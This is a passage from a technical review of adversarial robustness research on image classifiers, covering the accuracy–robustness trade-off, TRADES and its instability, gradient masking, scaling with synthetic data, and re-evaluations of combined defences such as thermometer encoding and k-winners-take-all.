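Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and that the task used by Tsipras and colleagues differs from real images because its classes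 overlap.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Applying the distance rule requires knowing where every possible image of a class lies. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, and a test image can easily be closer to a training image of another class than to any of its own. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, not everything the classes could contain. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument by suggesting that even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, networks may get their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse, and lose accuracy when robust training removes those patterns.

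*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that much data. In these tasks, the label can be any yes-or-no function of many features that are each +1 or −1. Taking each feature's sign undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so anyone who knows the function can build a robust classifier. But an arbitrary function has no pattern to generalise from, and the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so it can exceed the size of any dataset.

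Uncertain labels may also impose an unavoidable limit. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that they limit robust accuracy because a robust classifier must be right at every point around an input, including points where either class could be correct.

### Robust networks fail on new images

Yang and colleagues also compared accuracy on training and test images, which helps show where the failure arises. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD. The training accuracies under attack are calculated from the gaps they report.

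| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The TRADES network classifies 99% of the training images correctly and 91% of them under attack, so a network of this size can be accurate and robust on the same 50,000 images. However, the TRADES network can't do the same on images it hasn't seen. The training result is evidence against a direct conflict between accuracy and robustness, although a network can also memorise training images without resolving any conflict in the underlying task.

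If poor generalisation is the cause, ordinary remedies for overfitting should help. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 6 raised clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%, but raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Adding dropout to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy.

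The 48.6% is close to what Rice and colleagues measured for TRADES without early stopping, so dropout may have helped partly by reducing robust overfitting. Early stopping, a simpler method, may have provided part of the same gain.

### How correct examples can raise clean error

Adversarial training adds examples that are supposed to carry the right label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that adding even correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on clean inputs, including in linear regression without noise. They assume consistent perturbations, which leave the correct answer unchanged.

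Suppose the true weights on three features are (2, 0, 2), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 2. Many weight vectors fit this point. Assume the learner picks the shortest one, a common stand-in for how large models choose among perfect fits. It learns (0, 0, 2), which is wrong by 2 on the first weight and right on the others.

Now we add a perturbed version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 2. Fitting it requires the first two weights to add up to 2. The shortest solution splits that sum equally and gives (1, 1, 2), so each of the first two weights is wrong by 1.

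Which error is worse depends on the inputs the model will receive. If the features are uncorrelated and have average squares of 1, 10 and 1, the average squared error is 1 × 2² = 4 without the extra point and 1 × 1² + 10 × 1² = 11 with it. The extra point is correct, but it nearly triples the clean error because it makes the learner put weight on a feature that varies a lot and doesn't matter. With enough varied examples, the data determine all three weights, and an extra correct point no longer raises the error.

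Self-training helps earlier, because unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training finds weights that satisfy the same constraints while keeping predictions on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the ordinary model's. In the example, these weights are about (1.82, 0.18, 2), with an error of 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

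The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with the half-million unlabelled images collected by Carmon and colleagues. The attack used 20 gradient steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Plain adversarial training, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
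| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy for plain adversarial training and TRADES. But compared with ordinary training on the same extra images, plain adversarial training still loses 4.6 points of clean accuracy and TRADES loses 6.7. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would close the remaining gap.

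Whether robust training reduces clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. It did not for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. An ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% and 73.9%, and self-training raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%.

If limited data causes the trade-off, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training should close as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and it did harm only as the training set grew. Both patterns can hold at different training set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that,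 for weak enough attacks in a simple model, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero.

### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the training objective. Plain adversarial training trains the model to predict, at every perturbed input x′, the true class probabilities at the original input x. But those probabilities may change a little between x and x′. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurrier version is a cat with probability 0.7. A perfect model would predict exactly these probabilities, but the usual objective would give it a loss of KL((0.9, 0.1)‖(0.7, 0.3)) = 0.116 on the blurrier image. Training therefore favours a model whose predictions change less between nearby inputs than the true probabilities do.

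Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

SCORE = the average of [ the maximum over x′ within ε of KL( p_true(x′) ‖ p_model(x′) ) ]

The perfect model scores zero here and also has the lowest possible clean loss, so by definition the two aims agree.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so a trainer can't compute this error directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Write R for the usual robust error measured with that distance, and C for the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Then

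|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

Lowering R lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of robust overfitting.

Squared error replaced plain distances because they trained poorly, and a similar bound covers it. On a ResNet-18 tested with AutoAttack, replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error and capping the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. For plain adversarial training, the same changes added 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most about 0.4 points.

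With a million synthetic images and a larger network, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 60.78% and 60.89%. In the original β sweep, robust accuracy fell each time β was lowered.

The explanation for these gains is open to doubt. Squared error puts less pressure on the hardest examples than the KL divergence does, which might help under any definition of robustness. The constant C is also unknown for real images, so no one can check when training starts to over-smooth.

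The redefinition doesn't change the test either. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same within the budget. Under that assumption, the old and new definitions count the same predictions as errors, so a network that loses clean accuracy on the benchmark still loses it under the new definition. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an empirical trade-off remains when data are limited.

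### More images raise both accuracies

*Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the trade-off as a curve. Each architecture has its own curve, made up of the models whose clean loss cannot fall without their loss under attack rising. Changing β moves a model along this curve. More training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy, which changing β alone seldom does.

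The clearest evidence comes from training on synthetic images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. They trained networks on these images using TRADES at β = 5 and compared the results with earlier networks on RobustBench. All the networks in this table use the WRN-70-16 architecture and are tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

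| Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, older generator | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, newer generator | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rises by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. A better generator mainly helped clean accuracy, which rose by 3.4 points with a million images, while robust accuracy rose by 1.3. Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 50 million mainly helped robust accuracy, which rose by 5.2 points, although the networks given more images also trained for longer.

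The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the synthetic images drew on no outside photographs. They seem to work as very effective data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues found that using them eliminated robust overfitting.

Clean and robust accuracy also rose together on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best earlier network trained without outside data had 63.56% clean and 34.64% robust accuracy. The new one reached 75.22% and 42.67%, the top RobustBench result in early 2023. On Tiny ImageNet, using a generator trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Using a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%, so outside data helped far more.

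At the usual ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 now have almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones. The largest network of Wang and colleagues has 95.54% clean and 84.86% robust accuracy, while the ordinary networks in earlier comparisons had clean accuracies of about 95%. The ordinary networks were smaller and trained without synthetic images, so the comparison favours the robust one. The small difference is consistent with the theory of Deng and colleagues, in which the rise in clean loss grows with the square of ε for small budgets. Adversarial training shifts the best weights by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat around its minimum, a small shift raises it very little.

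At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection has 93.6% clean accuracy, still one or two points below ordinary networks.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models for more than making images. It adds a term to adversarial training that aligns the classifier's representations with those of a diffusion model. In its experiments, the diffusion model's representations were already partly robust, and the alignment improved adversarial training across several datasets and settings.

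### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If data and model size improve both accuracies, the next question is how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality. They fitted the results with the formula

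L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶻ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵉ

Here L is the TRADES loss at β = 5 on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and is zero for a perfect generator. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Larger networks reduce the first term, more images reduce the second, and only better images can reduce the third. Since L combines clean and attacked performance, the law doesn't predict clean accuracy separately.

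The best way to divide compute between network size and training images depends on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, ten times more compute should go into a network about 3.6 times larger and about 2.7 times more images. With the worst generator, the network should be 5.4 times larger, with 1.9 times more images, because the network learns less from additional poor images.

Using these rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network with 20% less training compute. Their best network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous best.

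They predict that with further scaling, robust accuracy will rise slowly and then plateau near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more than their best network used. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is fragile, and a better architecture or training method would change the constants. Still, the prediction suggests that scale alone won't solve the problem with current methods.

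Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the plateau by showing people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on AutoAttack's images, because roughly 10% of the images no longer fit their original labels. For example, the attack changed one image of a horse enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". The study was small, so the 10% figure is rough.

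This result is consistent with the distances measured by Yang and colleagues. In pixel values, the altered horse is still much closer to its original than to any image of another class in the dataset, so their distance rule would still label it "horse" even when people no longer do. But the result undermines the assumption that changes within the 8/255 budget never alter what an image shows. If people are right about these images, a classifier that labels them as people do loses robust accuracy on the benchmark without losing clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks to produce only images that still fit their original label.

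## When does TRADES look more robust than it is?

TRADES looks more robust than it is when PGD, the search it uses in training, fails to find harmful perturbations that still exist. This is a form of gradient masking, and it affects some training runs but not others, even when they differ only in random seed. Gradient masking had already made adversarial logit pairing, a closely related method, look more robust than it was.

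### Two ways to lower the penalty

The TRADES penalty is meant to measure the largest change in prediction that any allowed perturbation can cause, but training estimates it with ten PGD steps. This estimate can shrink because the decision boundary moves away from the image, which makes the network more robust. It can also shrink without any gain in robustness, if the loss around the image becomes so uneven that PGD fails to find the largest change.

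We can add a fine ripple, 0.02 sin(1000x₁) + 0.02 sin(1000x₂), to the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b of the two-input classifier from the earlier sections. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.04, so almost every decision stays the same. But its slope reaches 20 in each input, compared with 3 and 4 for the original score. The slope of the combined score has the right sign for only about 55% of input values, so PGD often steps in the wrong direction. An attacker who ignores the gradient and lowers both inputs by 0.1 still lowers the score by at least 0.62, compared with 0.7 without the ripple.

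When the search for adversarial examples fails, the measured penalty is small and the clean classification term dominates the TRADES loss. Training then resembles ordinary training, which gives no robustness. Plain adversarial training also depends on its search, but the TRADES search fails more easily because the gradient of the KL divergence it maximises is zero at the original image.

### Adversarial logit pairing

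*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training on the squared distance between a network's logits for a clean image and for its attacked copy. Logits are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The penalty was meant to train the network to treat the two images as a pair, since a shared class label does not indicate that they belong together.

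"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported that logit pairing raised robust accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 3.9% to 27.9%. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, and the baseline was adversarial training on a mix of clean and attacked images. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each tried to make the model choose one particular wrong class. They took at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, but the permitted range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that started at one end could not reach the other.

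In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the attack for longer. Raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, robust accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the network assign 98.6% of images to the class the attacker chose. The loss around some images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

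In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that needs less computation, penalises large logits and uses no attack in training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. "Mixed" means that they attacked half the training images.

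| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Logit pairing, clean classification loss | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Mixed, with logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Full, with logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

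Logit squeezing looks best under the ten-step attack but is the worst by a wide margin under the stronger attack. Logit pairing still adds about three points to mixed adversarial training but nothing to full adversarial training. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the last two rows are effectively tied. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or a distorted loss surface.

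The accuracy of a pre-trained Tiny ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. On the same dataset, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

Logit pairing's failure does not prove that TRADES fails too, despite their similarity. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained against targeted perturbations, which are weaker than worst-case perturbations, while TRADES searches for any perturbation that greatly changes the prediction. The released TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has kept about 53% robust accuracy under much stronger attacks than those that broke logit pairing. But other networks trained with the same loss can be much less robust.

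### Same settings, different seeds

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces networks whose accuracy is far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. These two runs used identical settings on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and differed only in the random seed:

| Run | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap |
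|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is normal, because AutoAttack is stronger. The second run's gap is more than four times as large. Choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would favour the second, which is only about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack. The same problem can arise within a single run, because early stopping usually relies on PGD accuracy on held-out images. Training several networks and keeping the one with the highest PGD accuracy increases the risk, because each extra run could produce a network with an inflated score.

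The study trained ten networks for each setting and identified four conditions that make instability more likely:

- a lower β, which gives the robustness penalty less weight
- a smaller batch size
- a higher learning rate
- more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10

Small batches and high learning rates both make weight updates noisier, which may help push a network into the masked state. A low β may matter because it weakens the penalty relative to the clean classification term, which favours steep, confident predictions. Both explanations are plausible, but counting failed runs can't confirm them.

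Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a setting fails. Even if all ten are stable, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Comparisons between settings are therefore better evidence than the count for any one setting.

Large differences between seeds also occur elsewhere in robustness research. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest. An earlier study of ordinary ImageNet accuracy found a standard deviation of only 0.1% over 50 seeds. Certified robustness is a proven lower bound, so its spread has different causes from the failures of TRADES, but in both cases a single trained network can be unrepresentative of the method.

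### Warning signs during training

One measure that the 2024 study used to diagnose masking is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which checks whether PGD has finished its job. Let x′ be the point where the attack stopped and g the gradient of its loss there. For an ℓ∞ budget,

FOSC(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If the loss were linear around x′, FOSC would be how much the loss could still rise within the budget. FOSC is zero when every input value has reached the limit in the direction that raises the loss.

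For the two-input classifier without the ripple, PGD with the true label ends with both inputs lowered by 0.1, and FOSC is zero. After the first step of 0.04, FOSC is 0.104, close to the 0.122 that the loss has left to rise. With the ripple, FOSC can exceed 1 even where both inputs are already 0.1 lower, because the local slope is steep and may point the wrong way. A high FOSC therefore means either that the attack stopped too early or that the gradient poorly predicts the loss in the rest of the permitted region.

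A low FOSC is less informative because FOSC can be zero even when the attack has achieved nothing. This happens when a network's scores are so large that its gradients vanish, which makes g zero. FOSC can therefore be used to detect a bumpy loss surface, but not always a flat one.

Masking can also show up when an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does. Mosbach and colleagues compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the slope from a network's outputs at random nearby points. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under PGD's default settings and 54.1% under SPSA. A network with full adversarial training kept 95.2% and 92.9%. SPSA was the stronger attack on both networks, so the larger gap distinguishes the masked one.

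Even SPSA missed most of the logit squeezing network's vulnerability. PGD with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 5.0%. A bumpy loss surface can also mislead gradient-free attacks that rely on local differences, such as SPSA.

A network can pass several such checks and still be less robust than it looks. Uesato and colleagues ran three on their strongest network. SPSA was no more effective than PGD (64.9% robust accuracy against 61.1%), the loss surface looked smooth, and random restarts mostly ended at similar losses. The MultiTargeted attack still lowered robust accuracy to 56.3%. On two of the images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, the final PGD loss varied between restarts, a sign of gradient masking that did not appear on most other images.

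*MemLoss* (2025) runs a similar check on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a TRADES-based method. The network's robust accuracy was 52.23% under 40 PGD steps, and more steps or restarts lowered it only slightly. The attack therefore did not stop too soon, but one using a different loss might still lower the accuracy further. The paper also uses AutoAttack, which is a better safeguard.

Running AutoAttack on a small sample during training would catch failures as large as the one on CIFAR-100. With 200 held-out images, the sampling error is about 3 points for a gap of 18 points and between 1 and 2 points for a gap of 4, so the two runs in the table would be easy to tell apart. A sudden rise in PGD accuracy is a good reason to run this check, since the unstable run had the higher PGD score.

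### Recovery and the noise remedy

In some unstable runs, the masking disappeared without intervention as training continued, and PGD accuracy stopped overstating robustness. A network's final result can therefore depend on whether training ends before or after such a recovery.

Based on these recoveries, the study proposes monitoring FOSC and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The noise shifts the images slightly, so PGD may work around the noisy images even if the loss surface makes it fail around the original training images. The study also recommends choosing more stable settings or retraining a network whose robustness was overestimated.

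Adding noise may not always cure gradient masking. Mosbach and colleagues used Gaussian noise throughout training for their logit squeezing networks, which still had badly masked gradients. Those networks never trained on adversarial perturbations, so they had no search for adversarial examples that the noise could restore. TRADES already has such a search, and making it effective again is an easier task. Even with the noise, a TRADES network needs the same AutoAttack test as any other.

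### What this means for choosing β

Low values of β are attractive because they preserve clean accuracy, but the 2024 result shows that they are also more likely to produce a network that only appears robust. The original β sweep measured robust accuracy only with 20 steps of PGD, so its figures for low β most need a stronger test.

This problem affects most published comparisons less because they use β = 5 or 6 and report AutoAttack results. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still follows the original recommendation and uses β = 6 with ten PGD steps for its TRADES baseline. Someone who lowers β because they expect few attacks, or who moves to a dataset with many classes, is working outside these well-tested settings.

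The study used only ResNet-18, so it is uncertain whether the risk extends to the much larger networks that lead the benchmarks. These networks also train on millions of synthetic images, often with much larger batches, which should make instability less likely if the same pattern holds. No independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared.

The earlier paper *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues, by contrast, that TRADES has relatively stable gradients because the clean classification term dominates its loss in the first epochs (passes through the training data). The two findings are compatible. A network that is stable early in training can still become unstable later, and a low β makes the clean term dominate throughout training.

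### Does VAT's one-step search carry the same risk?

In principle, VAT is more vulnerable to this problem than TRADES, because it measures the network's sensitivity only at the original image and then takes one long step. In the rippled example, the slope of the score at some inputs is (23, −16) instead of (3, 4). VAT's step of length 0.1 then changes the underlying score by only 0.018, while a step of the same length in the worst direction would change it by 0.5. The measured penalty would be close to zero even though the network is as sensitive as before.

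One-step searches that use labels do fail in this way. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on single-step perturbations suddenly loses all its accuracy under PGD, even on its training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this happening around epoch 13 of one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255. Accuracy under the one-step attack jumped just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The same happened with a second one-step attack, so the problem isn't specific to one search.

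Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, the slow decline in test robustness late in training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals only catastrophic overfitting, because a network with robust overfitting is still robust on the images it has seen. The remedy in *Fast is better than free* uses this difference by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when that accuracy collapses. TRADES already trains with PGD, so the check would need a different kind of attack.

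There is little direct evidence on VAT. Miyato and colleagues found that the measured penalty rose sharply when they replaced random perturbations with one power iteration, and that further iterations hardly increased it. But the extra iterations cover the same tiny neighbourhood, so they can't show whether a different perturbation at the full distance would do more harm.

The one-step VAT baseline of Uesato and colleagues kept about 39% robust accuracy, so it had not collapsed as catastrophically overfitted networks do. But it also trained on labelled images, and if its training used ten PGD steps to attack those images, as their own method did, this may have prevented a collapse.

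Masking would be a smaller problem for VAT's original purpose. If it misled the search, the penalty would be a weaker regulariser, but the reported gains in clean accuracy would still hold because measuring clean accuracy doesn't require an attack.

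## Do input transformations, randomness or ensembles strengthen an adversarially trained network?

On the available evidence, input transformations, randomness and ensembles mostly do not strengthen an adversarially trained network. Between 2018 and 2020, two groups of researchers re-examined six defences that combined adversarial training with one of these components, using attacks designed for the whole system. Four were less robust than adversarial training alone, one was about equally robust, and one was 1.4 percentage points more robust. The original papers had reported gains of up to about 30 points.

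### Measuring the gain

The effect of a second defence is a difference between two robust accuracies:

gain = robust accuracy of the combination − robust accuracy of the base network

Each of the two figures needs the strongest attack suited to that system. An attack that works well on the base network may fail on the combination only because it ignores the new component. Here is an invented example, in which the base network has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second defence transforms each image at random before classification:

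| Attack on the combination | Robust accuracy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations computed on the base network and replayed | 64% | +14 |
| PGD through the whole system, with one random draw per step | 58% | +8 |
| PGD through the whole system, averaging the gradient over many draws | 47% | −3 |

The system is the same in every row. An evaluation that stopped at the first or second attack would show a gain, although the component slightly weakens the network.

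The choice of baseline matters as much. If a combination with 47% robust accuracy is compared with an ordinary network with 0%, the 47-point difference includes the gain from adversarial training, so it can't be attributed to the second defence alone.

Even when measured carefully, both robust accuracies are upper bounds, so the difference between them does not bound the true gain in either direction. The difference usually overstates the gain, because attacks on plain networks are well developed, while an attack on a new combination is often a first attempt.

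### Why robustness does not add up

Suppose the base network resists attack on 50% of test images, and a filter undoes 40% of the perturbations that fool the network on the rest. If the attacker tries only one such perturbation per image, robust accuracy is 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70%. But an attacker who knows about the filter can keep searching for a perturbation that survives it. If each has an independent 60% chance of surviving, at least one of five survives 99% of the time, and robust accuracy falls to 50.5%. A gradient attack on the network and filter together searches far more efficiently than these independent tries.

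Adding a component can also make a classifier less robust. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 was too small to fool the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, whose score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, fell only from 1.386 to 0.686. Suppose we add a component that rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and both inputs are 0.399. Unaltered, they round to 0.4. The attacker lowers both to 0.299, which rounds to 0.2. The score falls by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, from 1.393 to −0.007, and the prediction becomes wrong.

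If both inputs had been 0.401, the same attack would have reached 0.301, which still rounds to 0.4, and the score would not have changed. Rounding fully protects some inputs but doubles the damage to others, so the average fall in the score over all starting values is the same as without rounding.

PGD would miss the successful attack because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get round this. The attacker uses the real component to compute the prediction, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. When "output equals input" replaces rounding in the gradient calculation, the gradient again points along (3, 4), and PGD with steps of 0.04 finds the error in three steps.

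Randomness lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly until the noise causes an error. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the worst perturbation, the score without noise is 0.686 and the prediction is correct. With noise, the score falls below zero in about 8.5% of draws, so an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 59% chance of at least one error. Averaging the score over many draws removes this weakness, but for a linear classifier it also restores the base network's decision, so the noise provides no benefit. In a deep network, averaging can change the decision, for better or worse.

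Some real defences misclassify images by chance in this way. Tramèr and colleagues found that a randomised defence built on generative models got unaltered test images wrong 5–10% of the time when it classified them repeatedly.

Other components discard information that the network needs. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of operations such as swirling, compression and noise to each image. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) reports a clean accuracy of about 48% on CIFAR-10 for the version with ten kinds of transformation. Its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, so it is below the roughly 53% that the released TRADES network keeps under AutoAttack.

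Transformed images also differ from those used in training. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around images like the training ones, but this stability may not extend to cropped, compressed or blurred versions. Retraining on transformed images removes the mismatch, but the attack used in training then has to succeed despite the transformation. If it seldom finds harmful perturbations, the network learns to resist only weak ones. Both re-evaluations give this weakness in the training attack as the probable reason why adding a component made adversarial training worse.

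### Thermometer encoding

The clearest early case is thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was designed to break the largely linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

The encoding's output changes in jumps, so ordinary PGD can't be applied directly. Its designers wrote a special attack for encoded inputs and also used it for adversarial training, with seven steps per image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, they reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training.

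Their results showed one of the warning signs of gradient masking. The special attack, with full access to the defended network, left accuracy at 80%, while perturbations computed without access, on a separate adversarially trained network, lowered it to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding using BPDA, replacing each jump with a ramp when computing gradients. This reduced the robust accuracy of the encoding alone to 0%. For the encoding combined with adversarial training, they reproduced the reported 80% under the original attack, but their own attack lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47–50%, so adding the encoding lowered robust accuracy by 17 to 20 points instead of raising it by 30. They attribute the loss to training on the weaker attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

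They also tested adversarial training with PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. PixelDefend's reported robust accuracy on an ordinary network was 46%, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no additional robustness.

### Combinations re-examined in 2020

Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated involved adversarial training.

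**k-winners-take-all** changes the network's activation function. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch many units on or off. The designers intended this to make the gradients useless to an attacker. Near a test image, the loss stayed flat and then jumped, even for perturbations of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% reported in the original paper.

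ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The original attack used BPDA but drew only one random mask per step. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), lowered robust accuracy from 50% to 32%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the preprocessing has more than 40% robust accuracy.

ME-Net's training on masked and reconstructed images did apparently make the classifier itself a little more robust. Tramèr and colleagues took a version without adversarial training, removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas ordinary networks usually fall to zero.

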